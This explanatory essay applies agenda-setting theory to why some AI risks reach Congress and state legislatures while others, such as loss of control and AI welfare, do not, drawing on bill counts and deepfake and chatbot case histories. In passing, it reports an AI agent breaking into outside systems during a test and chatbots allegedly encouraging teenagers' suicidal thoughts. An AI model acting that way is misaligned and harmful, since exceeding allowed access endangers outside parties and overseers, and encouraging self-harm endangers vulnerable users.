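# Why some AI risks never reach the legislative agenda

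## What is a legislative agenda, and how does a problem get onto it?

Agenda-setting is the process by which some problems get the government's attention while others, sometimes graver ones, do not. Political scientists have studied it for more than half a century, often in fields such as health and the environment. Artificial intelligence is a new case, in which legislators have faced many problems within a few years. These include sexual deepfakes (fake explicit images of real people), chatbots that people use as companions, and the data centers that run AI systems. They also include weapons that select or engage targets without a human decision each time, and loss of control, the risk that AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them. Deepfakes, chatbots and data centers moved up the agenda faster than limits on autonomous weapons or measures against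 loss of control.

The legislative agenda is the list of problems that a legislature is actively working on, as recorded in hearings, bills, committee votes and time on the floor. It is much shorter than the public agenda, which consists of the problems that the public and the press are paying attention to. John Kingdon, the political scientist who wrote *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), defined an agenda as the subjects to which officials "are paying some serious attention at any given time". The textbook chapter *Agendas and Agenda Setting*, which quotes him, also counts the list of issues on a politician's website as an agenda. That test is too broad for Congress, because listing an issue takes much less time than holding a hearing.

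Public concern about a problem does not reliably put it on the legislative agenda. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé 2026), a review for the Brookings Institution, describes a 2024 study by Schiff of whether social media attention to AI influences what Congress pays attention to. It did for AI in general, but only where people were discussing the economic side of AI. Public discussion of AI ethics had no influence, even though policymakers were paying more attention to ethics. A poll showing that most voters worry about AI is therefore poor evidence that a bill is coming.

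### The path of a bill

On March 23, 2023, a member of the US House of Representatives introduced H.R. 1734, a bill on federal research into street drugs that contain xylazine, an animal sedative. Introducing a bill is easy. A member submits it electronically or drops it into a wooden box on the House floor, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025). The Speaker, on the parliamentarian's advice, then refers it to every committee with jurisdiction over any of its subjects. The xylazine bill went only to the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology.

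Each committee receives far more bills than it can study, so its chair decides which ones get formal attention. The chair may hold a hearing, where invited witnesses speak for or against the idea, but a bill can advance without one. The more important step is the markup, a meeting where members amend the bill and vote on it. If a majority agrees, the committee reports the bill, which makes it eligible for a vote of the whole chamber. The Science Committee reported the xylazine bill on May 5. Committees rarely hold a markup on a bill they expect to vote down, so an unpopular bill usually dies without a vote.

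A reported bill goes on a calendar, where it may sit until the Congress ends. In the House, the majority party's leaders choose what comes to the floor, and they take up most bills under a fast procedure that allows 40 minutes of debate and no amendments but requires a two-thirds vote. In the Senate, a bill needs either every senator's consent or, in practice, 60 of 100 votes to end debate. The xylazine bill passed easily, in the House on May 11 and in the Senate on June 22, and President Biden signed it on December 19.

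Few bills get that far. The xylazine bill was introduced in the 118th Congress, which ran from January 2023 to January 2025. The counts below add the first-year figures from the Congressional Record's *Final Résumé of Congressional Activity* (2024) to the second-year figures from its *Final Résumé of Congressional Activity* (2026).

| Step | Bills | Share of bills introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Members introduced | 16,202 | 100% |
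| A committee in the bill's own chamber reported | 1,378 | 8.5% |
| The bill's own chamber passed | 935 | 5.8% |
| Became law | 269 | 1.7% |

The last row comes from two National Archives lists of laws. *118th Congress* has 34 from the first session, and its companion list has 240 from the second. Five of those 274 laws began as joint resolutions, not as bills, which leaves 269 bills.

Roughly nine in ten bills never got out of committee. Most of the bills that passed one chamber did not pass the other. Vetoes hardly mattered, since Biden vetoed only one ordinary bill in the two years, which would have added district judges.

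The steps do not form a strict sequence, because leaders can bring a bill to the floor without going through a committee. For example, the Senate passed a bill on the security of senators' rented offices the day it was introduced. The total number of bills is also slightly inflated, because Representative Andy Biggs of Arizona introduced 521 funding bills in a single day. Excluding them raises the share that committees reported only to 8.8 percent. The figures also come from a Congress that passed the fewest bills in decades, according to Axios' *The 118th Congress passed the fewest bills in decades* (2024).

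A bill can fail while its contents become law. Volden and Wiseman (2025), in *Highlights from the New 118th Congress Legislative Effectiveness Scores*, traced the text of bills into other measures. Don Bacon, a Nebraska Republican, sponsored 59 bills. One passed the House and none became law, but substantial parts of 11 were enacted inside other members' bills. Often these were must-pass bills, which Congress enacts nearly every year and to which members can attach other provisions. The usual example is the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy law. Counting only free-standing AI laws therefore misses some of what Congress has done about AI.

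Committees also do less lawmaking than they once did. Jonathan Lewallen, a political scientist interviewed in the Niskanen Center's *Do Congressional Committees Still Make Policy?* (2021), found that committees hold fewer hearings on legislation than in the 1980s and advance a smaller share of the bills they receive. He blames partisanship itself less than changes in rules and practice that gave party leaders more control. He found no comparable fall in the number of substantive laws, apart from a dip from 2011 to 2016. But the route through committee, which a new and unfamiliar problem would normally take, has narrowed.

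### Why attention is scarce

The House sat for about 1,253 hours over those two years. If it had divided that time equally among the 10,556 bills its own members introduced, each would have had about seven minutes, with no time left for Senate bills, resolutions or speeches.

Legislatures are short of attention as well as floor time. Jones and Baumgartner (2005) observe in *The Politics of Attention* that policymakers rarely lack information. Agencies, lobbyists, think tanks and constituents send them information of varying quality on hundreds of subjects at once, and the hard task is deciding what to ignore. A government has to choose its problems before it can look for solutions, unlike the decision-maker economists usually picture, who already knows the problem. Choosing one problem means setting others aside for the time being.

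Jones and Baumgartner conclude that governments respond out of proportion to the signals they receive. Officials overlook a worsening problem for years and then react all at once. They can also overreact to weak evidence, as Jones and Baumgartner argue the Bush administration did when it attacked Iraq over weapons of mass destruction. There is no fixed level of severity at which a problem reaches the agenda. The same warning may lead to action in a quiet year and be ignored in a busy one, because the agenda is already full. A problem's chances also depend on who has organized around it and which party is in power.

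If Jones and Baumgartner are right, a legislature's silence about an AI risk is weak evidence of how serious its members would think the risk was if they considered it.

### Kingdon's three streams

Scarcity explains why most problems wait for a place on the legislative agenda, but Kingdon wanted to know why a particular problem gets one. He interviewed more than 240 participants in federal policymaking, mainly in transportation and health, as Mucciaroni recounts in *The garbage can model and the study of the policy-making process*. He started from a 1972 paper by Cohen, March and Olsen, which described organizations, including universities, as "collections of choices looking for problems".

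Kingdon described three streams that run through government more or less independently. In the problem stream, people come to see a situation as something government should fix, perhaps because a statistic worsens, a program draws complaints or a focusing event (a sudden, rare, harmful event such as a disaster) draws attention to it. In the policy stream, specialists draft proposals, criticize them and discard those that would not work or would cost too much. The politics stream consists of elections, shifts in the national mood and interest group campaigns.

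A problem gets onto the agenda when the streams join, which can happen only during a policy window, a short period in which a recognized problem, a ready proposal and favorable politics coincide. Someone usually has to join them, and Kingdon called such people policy entrepreneurs. They spend time and money on a proposal and wait for a problem to attach it to.

A solution often has to be ready before a problem gets attention, because attention shifts abruptly to another problem before anyone can work out options from scratch (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016). Suppose a bridge collapses and legislators want to act within weeks. An engineer who has had an inspection standard ready for ten years can hand it over, but a committee that starts from nothing will still be taking evidence when press coverage has moved on. Cairney and Zahariadis add that most windows close before anyone has used them.

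### Long calm and sudden change

Kingdon describes a process in constant movement, but he doesn't explain why so much policy stays the same for decades. Baumgartner and Jones addressed this question in their 1993 book *Agendas and Instability in American Politics*. They called their answer punctuated equilibrium, a term borrowed from paleontology, where it describes how species change little for long periods and then change fast.

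The calm comes from what they call a policy monopoly. A small group of insiders, typically some officials, the legislators on the relevant committee and a few interest groups, handles a subject among themselves. An institutional arrangement that limits who takes part and an agreed image of what the subject is about protect their position. *Punctuated Equilibrium* (Cairney, 2011) describes how insiders keep others away by presenting the problem as mostly solved, or as too dull or technical for anyone else to bother with. This doesn't require a conspiracy, because senior politicians cannot follow everything and are glad to leave most subjects to people who know those subjects.

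Change begins when outsiders attack the image. In the 1950s people associated civilian nuclear power with progress, but by the 1960s they had come to associate it with environmental danger, unsafe workplaces and the spread of weapons. Some of the facts had changed, but opponents had also persuaded people to give weight to facts that specialists already knew. Outsiders can also go venue-shopping, which means taking the issue to another body that can decide it, such as a different committee, a court or a state legislature. A new venue brings in participants who see the problem differently, and their views attract still more attention. Because this process reinforces itself, change tends to be large when it comes. Baumgartner and Jones found that the old arrangements were destroyed or radically altered in fields including tobacco, pesticides, trucking and telecommunications.

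Attention does not last, either. Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, proposed that public interest in a domestic problem passes through five stages. At first, experts know about the problem but the public does not. Then an event causes alarm and a burst of optimism about fixing it, people realize what a remedy would cost, interest declines, and the problem enters a long period of low attention with occasional revivals. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, compared this cycle with the record of US government organizations and found that changes in organizational activity peaked during the height of public concern or just after it. If that holds generally, advocates have to get what they want before concern fades.

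### What would count against these theories

Kingdon's theory can never be wrong if we infer from a bill's passage that the streams joined and from its failure that one of them was missing. This complaint is familiar in the field. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, found 334 articles from 2014 to 2022 that applied the framework, and they acknowledge the criticism that such work lacks rigor and fails to define or measure its main concepts consistently.

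The remedy is to choose indicators for each stream beforehand. Cairney and Zahariadis have suggested some, which Signé lists. For problems, they include a sudden change in a statistic or a focusing event; for policies, whether a proposal is technically feasible and affordable; and for politics, whether the governing party "owns" the subject and how well organized the opposition is. Researchers could then look for evidence against Kingdon, such as legislators regularly taking up problems for which nobody had a proposal, or problems with all three conditions in place faring no better than problems with two. A single missed window proves little, because he expected most windows to close unused.

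Punctuated equilibrium would be hard to defend if policy generally changed in step with the severity of problems, or if closed groups of insiders often made large changes without a rise in attention or a new venue. Because the theory describes a pattern across many subjects over many years, it gives little help in predicting which subject will see a large change next. Jones and Baumgartner (2005), in *A Model of Choice for Public Policy*, concede that the original theory explained change within such insider groups and was not a complete model of how governments choose. Downs's cycle is the easiest of the three to refute, because a problem that held the public's interest for decades, even when people fully understood the costs of solving it, would contradict it.

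Researchers who study agendas find their cases in hearings and bills, so they miss problems that nobody raised. Some problems go unraised by accident, and others because someone used power to keep them from coming up, which political scientists call a nondecision. Studying only the problems that reached the agenda makes any feature they share look like a cause. Researchers can test causes better by comparing risks that advanced with similarly serious risks that did not.

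### Three outcomes

Such a comparison needs agreed outcomes, and getting a problem onto the agenda is different from getting a law passed. Kingdon's original theory was mostly about getting onto the agenda. In a 2015 revision that Signé summarizes, Herweg and colleagues split the policy window in two. The agenda window yields a proposal, and in the decision window party numbers and the power to block determine whether the proposal survives.

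An AI risk can be in one of three positions. It has never been raised if it has had no hearing, bill, committee vote or floor time, however much the press has written about it. It has been raised but not acted on if it has had any of these but legislators have not enacted a rule. This category includes both a risk that got a single hearing and one addressed by a bill that passed one chamber and failed in the other, so it matters how far a measure got. A risk has been acted on if the legislature has enacted something that addresses it, whether as a separate law or as a few paragraphs in the NDAA. The same risk can be in different positions in different legislatures, and Congress may never have discussed a risk on which California or the European Union has already legislated.

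## Which AI risks get hearings and bills, and which do not?

The AI provisions Congress has enacted deal mostly with defense and security, and most order studies or support research. The bills members introduced in 2025 and 2026 more often concerned consumers, especially children who use chatbots. Few bills before the summer of 2026 addressed catastrophic risks from the most capable models, including loss of control. Hardly anyone in Congress has proposed a law on AI concentrating power in a few hands, failures among interacting AI systems, or the welfare of AI systems.

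The evidence for this pattern comes from three studies and two trackers. They count different things, and some of the counts are weaker evidence than they appear.

### What Congress has enacted

The Emerging Technology Observatory, a data project at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, maintains AGORA, an archive of AI laws, regulations and standards. The observatory's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* covers 147 AI-related measures that Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025, most of them parts of National Defense Authorization Acts.

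The 147 records represent far fewer laws. *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)*, by Arnold, Schiff and colleagues, explains that the archive's staff divide a large law into separate records, one for each distinct part that deals with AI. Congress enacted five NDAAs in the period, so at least 74 of the 147 records come from five laws. The NDAA for fiscal year 2021 accounts for three of the examples that ETO prints: Coast Guard reviews of unmanned vessels, grants for teaching subjects such as AI to high school cadets, and a study of the online exploitation of service members.

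ETO's analysts sorted the records by what they do and by what they guard against. Most of them commission studies, assess systems, fund research and training, bring people together or call for further guidance. Very few set performance requirements or create new institutions.

The analysts distinguish risks, which are features of a system that make harm more likely (such as bias or poor security), from harms, which are the consequences. About twice as many records address risks as harms. The most common risk is security, followed by reliability and then safety. More than half of the security records concern cybersecurity. The most common harms are damage to health or safety, violations of rights and damage to infrastructure. ETO suggests that Congress may care more about understanding and using AI than about its downsides.

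Some of these labels are broader than they sound. The "safety" records include provisions meant to ensure that military systems can operate autonomously where GPS does not work, which has at least as much to do with completing a mission as with protecting anyone. Safety's third place is therefore weak evidence of whether Congress has dealt with dangers from advanced AI. Security's first place is unsurprising because most of these provisions became law as part of a defense bill, where it would have been harder to include a provision on, say, hiring discrimination.

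### A language model reads a thousand documents

Researchers at the MIT AI Risk Initiative and CSET have used the same archive to ask more broadly how well AI laws, regulations and standards cover each of 24 kinds of risk. The kinds come from a taxonomy that MIT researchers built from more than 700 risks described in 65 earlier publications. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, 2025) reported a pilot in which five language models and six human reviewers rated the same six documents. Based on the results, the researchers chose Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which then rated more than 950 documents, according to CSET. An April 2026 update, announced in CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026), raised the total to more than 1,000.

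The MIT AI Risk Initiative lists the risks that the most and the fewest documents cover.

| Most covered | Least covered |
|---|---|
| Security vulnerabilities and attacks on AI systems | AI welfare and rights |
| Governance failure | Risks from multiple interacting AI systems |
| Lack of capability or robustness | Economic and cultural devaluation of human effort |
| Loss of privacy | Centralization of power |
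| Lack of transparency | Environmental harm |

The high rank of "governance failure" in the left-hand column should be disregarded because the model did not understand the term well enough, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* page. The page also reports that the model tends to credit a document with covering a risk whenever the document contains governance language. This bias inflates coverage, so the right-hand column is more believable than the left. Even with this bias, the model found little about AI welfare in a thousand documents, so they probably contain little about it.

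The project has other limits. Most of the documents are U.S. federal documents in English. Six documents is a small test for choosing a model, and a systematic validation was still under way when the MIT AI Risk Initiative described the version based on data from March 23, 2026. ETO's study also draws on AGORA, so its agreement with the project about security is weaker support than it looks. ETO used human annotators and the MIT team used a model, so the shared result probably doesn't come from how either read the documents, but it could come from which documents are in the archive.

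Loss of control is in neither column because its category in the taxonomy, "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", ranks somewhere in the middle. By this measure it is less neglected than AI welfare or power, though lenient scoring by the model may have raised its rank.

### What state committees wrote about

Legislators also produce reports while they are still making up their minds about AI. By the time of a July 2026 study, 31 states had set up committees, task forces or working groups on AI, and 18 of these had published a report. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) covers all 18 reports, which date from 2020 to 2025. It records every explicit mention of a risk, assigns it to one or more of the same 24 kinds, and compares the results with the 65 publications behind the taxonomy.

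| Risk | Share of state reports | Share of research publications |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 61% | 63% |
| Unequal performance across groups | 50% | 17% |
| Lack of transparency | 50% | 33% |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 44% | 40% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 16% | 57% |
| Centralization of power | 16% | 41% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 11% | 25% |
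| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 5% | 33% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 0% | 48% |
| Risks from multiple interacting AI systems | 0% | 3% |
| AI welfare and rights | 0% | 3% |

The paper gives two figures for cyberattacks and weapons, 13 percent in the text and 16 percent in the table. Only the table's figure can be right, because two of the 18 reports would be 11.1 percent and three would be 16.7.

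No committee mentioned the risk of AI pursuing goals of its own, which appears in about half of the research sample. That gap is too large to put down to chance. With only 18 reports, though, a difference of a few points means little, and Migineishvili and colleagues used a lenient cutoff when they flagged individual risks as over- or under-represented.

The comparison somewhat overstates the difference between legislators and researchers. The research publications are in the sample because they classify AI risks, and a catalog of risks tends to list everything. A committee with a few months and a governor's instructions will not, and some of the committee reports are only five pages long. The study also counted only risks that a report named. Georgia's committee recommended keeping a person involved in AI decisions in sensitive sectors, and New Jersey's told agencies to keep humans involved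 when they use generative AI. Both measures partly address the risk of losing control of a system, though neither committee named that risk.

The bottom two rows of the table cover AI welfare and interacting systems. Researchers hardly write about these subjects either, at least in catalogs of risk, so legislators who ignore them are giving them about as little attention as experts do. In Kingdon's terms, the problem stream and the policy stream are both nearly empty. Loss of control is a much better test of why a known risk fails to reach an agenda, because experts often warned about it but the reports left it out.

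Who attended may be part of the answer. New Jersey's committee heard from 35 outside participants, including 19 from industry, 11 from universities and 3 from civic groups. Economic growth was also a stated aim of 11 of the 18 committees, and across sectors the reports gave significantly more space to AI's benefits than to its risks. Even so, 15 committees said they wanted AI governed responsibly, an aim that would have allowed them to raise almost any danger.

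### Hearings and bills in Congress, 2025 and 2026

Neither archive study shows what the current Congress has been doing, so the next table combines two trackers. Its data on meetings comes from *Hearings*, an online list of congressional committee meetings with AI in the title or in the committee's name. The list has 40 entries dated from March 25, 2025 to May 21, 2026. Seven qualify only through the committee's name, including a hearing on court packing scheduled by a House Judiciary subcommittee whose remit includes AI. The titles of seven others, mostly meetings on several bills at once, do not make the connection with AI clear. The remaining 26 meetings were visibly about AI.

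For bills, the table uses the law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), last updated on August 3, 2026. The count covers the 74 measures in the tracker's sections on consumer protection, AI developers and deployers, and employment, with a House bill and its Senate companion counted as one. It excludes the section on directives to federal agencies, which consists largely of studies, task forces and research programs.

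| Risk | Meetings | Bills | Furthest any of the bills got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 2 | 13 | Passed the House |
| China and chip exports | 4 | 9 | Introduced |
| Jobs, skills and workplaces | 6 | 9 | Passed the House |
| Copyright and control of one's likeness | 1 | 7 | Introduced |
| Sexual deepfakes | 0 | 5 | Became law |
| Fraud and scams | 0 | 5 | Introduced |
| Deceptive election content | 0 | 4 | Introduced |
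| Catastrophic risks from frontier models | 1 | 4 | Introduced |
| Data centers and electricity | 2 | 1 | Introduced |
| Concentration of power | 0 | 1 | Introduced |
| Failures among interacting AI systems | 0 | 1 | Introduced |
| AI welfare | 0 | 0 | None |

The remaining 10 meetings and 15 bills cover AI policy in general, AI's uses in fields such as health care, or subjects too varied to group. Sorting involved some judgment, so another reader might put a bill or two in a different row.

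Chatbots have by far the most bills, with 13, ten of them mainly about children. Sexual deepfakes are the only one of these risks with a law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed on May 19, 2025. It makes publishing sexually exploitative images without consent a crime and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of notice. No meeting on the list has sexual deepfakes in its title, so a risk can evidently get a law without many hearings. Hearings don't reliably lead to laws either. All six meetings on jobs and skills belong to one series, "Building an AI-Ready America", by the House Committee on Education and Workforce and its subcommittees, so one interested committee can account for most of the hearings on a subject.

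Four bills address catastrophic risks from frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. They would require developers to report incidents and be able to shut a system down, let companies share information about AI security risks without breaching antitrust law, and set up audits and federal oversight. Judging by their bill numbers, members introduced all four in the House after mid-May 2026. This count excludes the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senator Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025. The only meeting in that row was a House hearing on AI and biosecurity. No title on the list mentions loss of control.

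No title mentions autonomous weapons either. They have no row in the table because limits on them would be orders to the Pentagon, which the tracker classes as directives to agencies. That omitted section also contains several bills on chips and on foreign AI, so the table understates attention to China.

Steptoe chose bills to reflect selected topics and does not claim to list them all. Its only entry for data centers is a proposed moratorium on building them, although members had also introduced at least two other bills, one on how much data centers add to families' electricity costs and one on how companies choose sites. A bill marked "Introduced" in the last column may also have advanced in committee. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September, and that one of them would require developers of advanced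 AI to report incidents and undergo outside audits.

The table stops before the burst of proposals in the autumn of 2026. An early sign was the Secure AI Development Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced on July 21, the day OpenAI said that one of its agents had broken into outside systems during a test. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) describes the bill as a framework for testing frontier models before release. *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by mid-September the Senate had proposals for a kill switch, a ban on superintelligence and a broader safety law, with no vote scheduled on any of them. A count through December would therefore show more bills on frontier models, but probably not more laws, since Republican senators blocked attempts in September to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau,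 Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

### Why a count is only a proxy

Migineishvili and colleagues call their frequencies "only a rough proxy" for attention, and the same is true of every number above. One reason is that documents counted equally can differ greatly in what they would do. The FRONTIER Act, one of the four bills on frontier models, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The AI-WISE Act would have the Small Business Administration add AI lessons to its online training. Of the two, only the AI-WISE Act has passed the House.

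Legislators also copy from each other. *Making Sense of AI Policy Using Computational Tools* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2026) describes an analysis of 1,804 state and federal bills on AI and automated decisions from 2023 to April 2025. Proposals that seem to move in parallel often borrow and refine one another's language, according to the full report by the American Civil Liberties Union and Brown University's Center for Tech Responsibility (ACLU and CNTR, 2026). This matters most in the states, where legislators introduced 1,208 AI-related bills in 2025, by MultiState's count in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*. If ten states introduce versions of the same text, a tally counts ten bills, but the text may have been drafted once and then adopted in ten much smaller decisions. Those decisions are still some evidence of demand, but weaker than ten separate inquiries would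 be.

The AGORA archive generally excludes laws that predate modern machine learning, even when they apply to AI. It leaves out the Civil Rights Act of 1964, for example, but would include a regulation applying that act to a discriminatory algorithm. A risk that old law already covers can therefore look neglected when legislators have seen no need for a new statute. Concentration of power may be a partial example, since antitrust law is more than a century old, though nobody wrote it with AI in mind.

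Human coders disagree as well. AGORA's team had two separate pairs of annotators code 21 documents. Their agreement averaged 0.83, where 1 is perfect, but was as low as 0.43 for individual codes. The broad ranking of risks is probably still reliable, but the exact order of adjacent risks may not be.

Document counts alone cannot show that a risk gets too little attention, because that depends on how serious the risk is. A survey by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland tried to measure seriousness directly by asking participants to judge the likelihood and severity of 24 kinds of AI risk over five years. TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk* reports that labor impacts and concentration of power are handled with far less urgency than other risks. Ratings like these are still opinions, but they help in interpreting the counts, since a count of zero would need no explanation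 if experts rated the risk as minor.

### Risks with almost no legislation

Interacting systems and AI welfare are at or near the bottom of every list above. Concentration of power came up in a few of the state reports, but it is among the least covered risks in the MIT map and has only one bill in the congressional table. Some bills touch on these subjects, but their sponsors were usually trying to address another problem.

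Concentration of power is the worry that AI will give a few companies, governments or individuals far more economic or political control than they could otherwise have had. The nearest measure in the table is the Protecting AI and Cloud Competition in Defense Act, which sets requirements for how the Pentagon buys cloud services and AI models. The competition in its title is among the Pentagon's suppliers. The data center moratorium that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed addresses a broader version of the worry. It would prevent construction from resuming until Congress had passed a law ensuring, among other things, that the economic gains from AI benefit workers. A tracker naturally lists the bill under data centers, and most voters would too.

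Some failures arise only when systems interact, as when trading programs set off one another's sales. Senator Amy Klobuchar's Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act comes closest to addressing them. It would ban pricing algorithms that use competitors' nonpublic data, which is one way software at rival firms could keep prices high together. But price-fixing is an old concern that already has a body of law and a constituency of customers annoyed by it. Warner's AI AGENT Act would require large platforms to let people delegate online tasks to AI agents, and would have the Federal Trade Commission write rules for the agents' providers. The bill's summary does not mention what might go wrong when many such agents deal with one another.

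AI welfare is the question of whether AI systems could have interests that people ought to respect. No bill or meeting in the table deals with it. In the states, the subject has come up mostly through measures that deny AI systems legal standing. A 2024 Utah law forbids government bodies to recognize AI, land, bodies of water and other nonhuman things as legal persons. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from legal personhood. A crude tally might count both as legislation on AI rights, although they are meant to settle the question before anyone can raise it in court or in a legislature.

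## How did deepfakes, companion chatbots and data centers reach the agenda?

Since 2024, at least one chamber of Congress has passed bills on sexual deepfakes, children's use of chatbots and the electricity costs of data centers. Only the deepfake bill became law. Teenage victims lobbied for it, and parents whose children had died lobbied for the chatbot bills. Data centers had no comparable victims, but households worried about their electricity bills and residents did not want the buildings nearby. Two ideas from political science, one about sudden events and one about blame, partly explain how all three issues got attention.

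### Events and blame

Kingdon thought a problem often needs a push from a disaster, a powerful symbol or a policymaker's personal experience. Thomas Birkland (2018), a political scientist who studies disasters, considers this too broad and notes that later researchers mostly kept only the part about sudden, unpredictable events.

Birkland's 1997 definition of a focusing event has five parts. The event is sudden and relatively rare. It does harm, or shows that worse harm is possible, and the harm falls on a particular place or community. The public and policymakers learn of it at almost the same time. The last condition matters because officials and companies usually know about a hazard first, which gives them time to agree on what kind of problem it is. They did not have that time when the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground off Alaska in March 1989.

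An event alone does not produce a law. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, found that most of the natural disasters and industrial accidents in the study changed which issues dominated the agenda in their field. What happened next depended partly on who was already working on the subject, because groups try to widen an issue after an event or to contain it. After each earthquake, a community of engineers and seismologists had proposals to offer. Hurricanes long had no comparably organized community, and Congress tended to respond with relief money. Congress had argued about liability for oil spills since the 1970s, and environmental groups were ready when the Exxon Valdez ran aground. The Oil Pollution Act became law the next year.

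Deborah Stone argued in "Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas" (Political Science Quarterly, 1989) that a bad condition becomes a political problem only when people can trace it to someone's conduct, and that until then they see it as bad luck. A textbook chapter, *Developing Causal Stories*, lists her four kinds of explanation. An accidental cause is nobody's fault, as with a flood. An intentional cause involves someone who knowingly did harm, such as a cigarette maker that understood what tobacco does. A mechanical cause works through something people set up to run without them, such as a machine or a bureaucratic routine. An inadvertent cause is the side effect of an action taken for another reason, whether through ignorance or carelessness.

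People who want a law therefore try to present a harm as intentional, or at least as the result of carelessness. Those they accuse try to present it as an accident. A company whose product hurt someone will often blame a freak occurrence or a single employee's mistake.

### Sexual deepfakes

In October 2023, classmates used AI to make fake nude images of two 14-year-olds, Elliston Berry in Aledo, Texas, and Francesca Mani in Westfield, New Jersey. The images of Berry stayed on Snapchat for months, until the office of Texas Senator Ted Cruz contacted the company. Both girls became campaigners and lobbied in Washington (Chow, 2025).

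Neither incident meets Birkland's definition, since similar things had happened at other schools and neither made national news the day it happened. The closest thing to a focusing event came in January 2024, when users of the social network X spread fake explicit images of the singer Taylor Swift. One post drew more than 45 million views before X took it down. Senators introduced the DEFIANCE Act within a week, which would let victims sue the people who make or share such images. The Senate passed it that July without objection, but the House never voted on it before the Congress ended. The Senate passed it again in January 2026, after people used Grok, the chatbot built into X, to undress women and children in photographs.

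A different bill, the Take It Down Act, became law first. Cruz and Senator Amy Klobuchar introduced it in June 2024, with a 48-hour deadline for platforms to remove images, according to Mithani (2025). The Senate passed it in December 2024. House leaders added it to a must-pass year-end spending package, then dropped it when they cut the package down. FOX 13's *Pres. Trump signs 'Take It Down Act' bill* describes this only as stalling.

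The bill then moved quickly. Cruz, who had just become chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, reintroduced it in January 2025, and the Senate passed it unanimously on February 13. Melania Trump hosted a White House roundtable on March 3 that included Berry, by then 15. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the bill almost unanimously in April, and the House passed it 409 to 2 on April 28. President Trump signed it three weeks later, eleven months after it was first introduced.

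According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Applauds Presidential Signing of the TAKE IT DOWN Act*, Cruz credited the campaigners Berry, Mani, Breeze Liu and Brandon Guffey when Trump signed the bill. Their advocacy was important, but it can't fully explain why the bill passed, because Berry and Mani were already campaigning in 2024, when it failed. The changes between the two attempts were in what Kingdon called the politics stream. One party now controlled both chambers and the White House, the bill's sponsor chaired the committee that handled it, and the first lady had taken up the cause.

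The remedy was also familiar. Platforms have removed copyrighted material on notice since a 1998 law, so a deadline for removing nude images required no new kind of institution. Meta, Snap and other large platforms endorsed the bill. Most objectors were privacy and encryption advocates, who feared that the bill could reach private messages and that people would file false complaints to get lawful material removed. Privacy Daily's *House Passes Take It Down Act on Near-Unanimous Vote Despite Privacy Concerns* (2025) quotes a description of the bill as only "half-right" because Congress could have fixed the language. These objections lost the bill few votes. Prosecutors won the first conviction under the act in April 2026, according to Leodex's *TAKE IT DOWN Act becomes law*, and the platforms' duty to remove images took effect in May.

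Comparing the two bills shows that the incidents behind them did little to determine how far each got. The DEFIANCE Act followed the more famous incident, was introduced five months before the Take It Down Act, and would have burdened platforms less because it let victims sue individuals. It still did not get as far, and nobody in the White House campaigned for it as Melania Trump did for the Take It Down Act.

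### Companion chatbots

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with characters on the platform Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI in August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) describes the case of Juliana, a girl in Colorado who started using chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year.

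These deaths were not sudden public events either. Families learned of the conversations afterwards, and the public learned of the deaths months later from lawsuits, so Stone's idea fits better than Birkland's definition. A suicide usually has many causes, and people tend to treat it as a private tragedy. But chatbot conversations leave a transcript, so the parents' lawyers could quote what a product had written to a child and point to the design choices behind it. They presented the deaths as the result of a company's carelessness. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Raine's death. The parents did not have to win in court for legislators to take up their account.

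On September 16, 2025, Garcia testified alongside Raine's father, Matthew, before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican. A Texas mother testified anonymously about harm to her son. Six weeks later Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the GUARD Act. In November a House subcommittee held a hearing on the risks and benefits of chatbots, with two psychiatrists and a privacy researcher as witnesses.

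The GUARD Act would ban AI companions for minors, require chatbots to disclose that they are not human, and create criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or solicit them to harm themselves. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on April 30, 2026, while parents of children who had died or harmed themselves watched, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). The vote was 22 to 0. Before the vote, Hawley read testimonials from families and told the committee, "This has got to stop," according to Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school.

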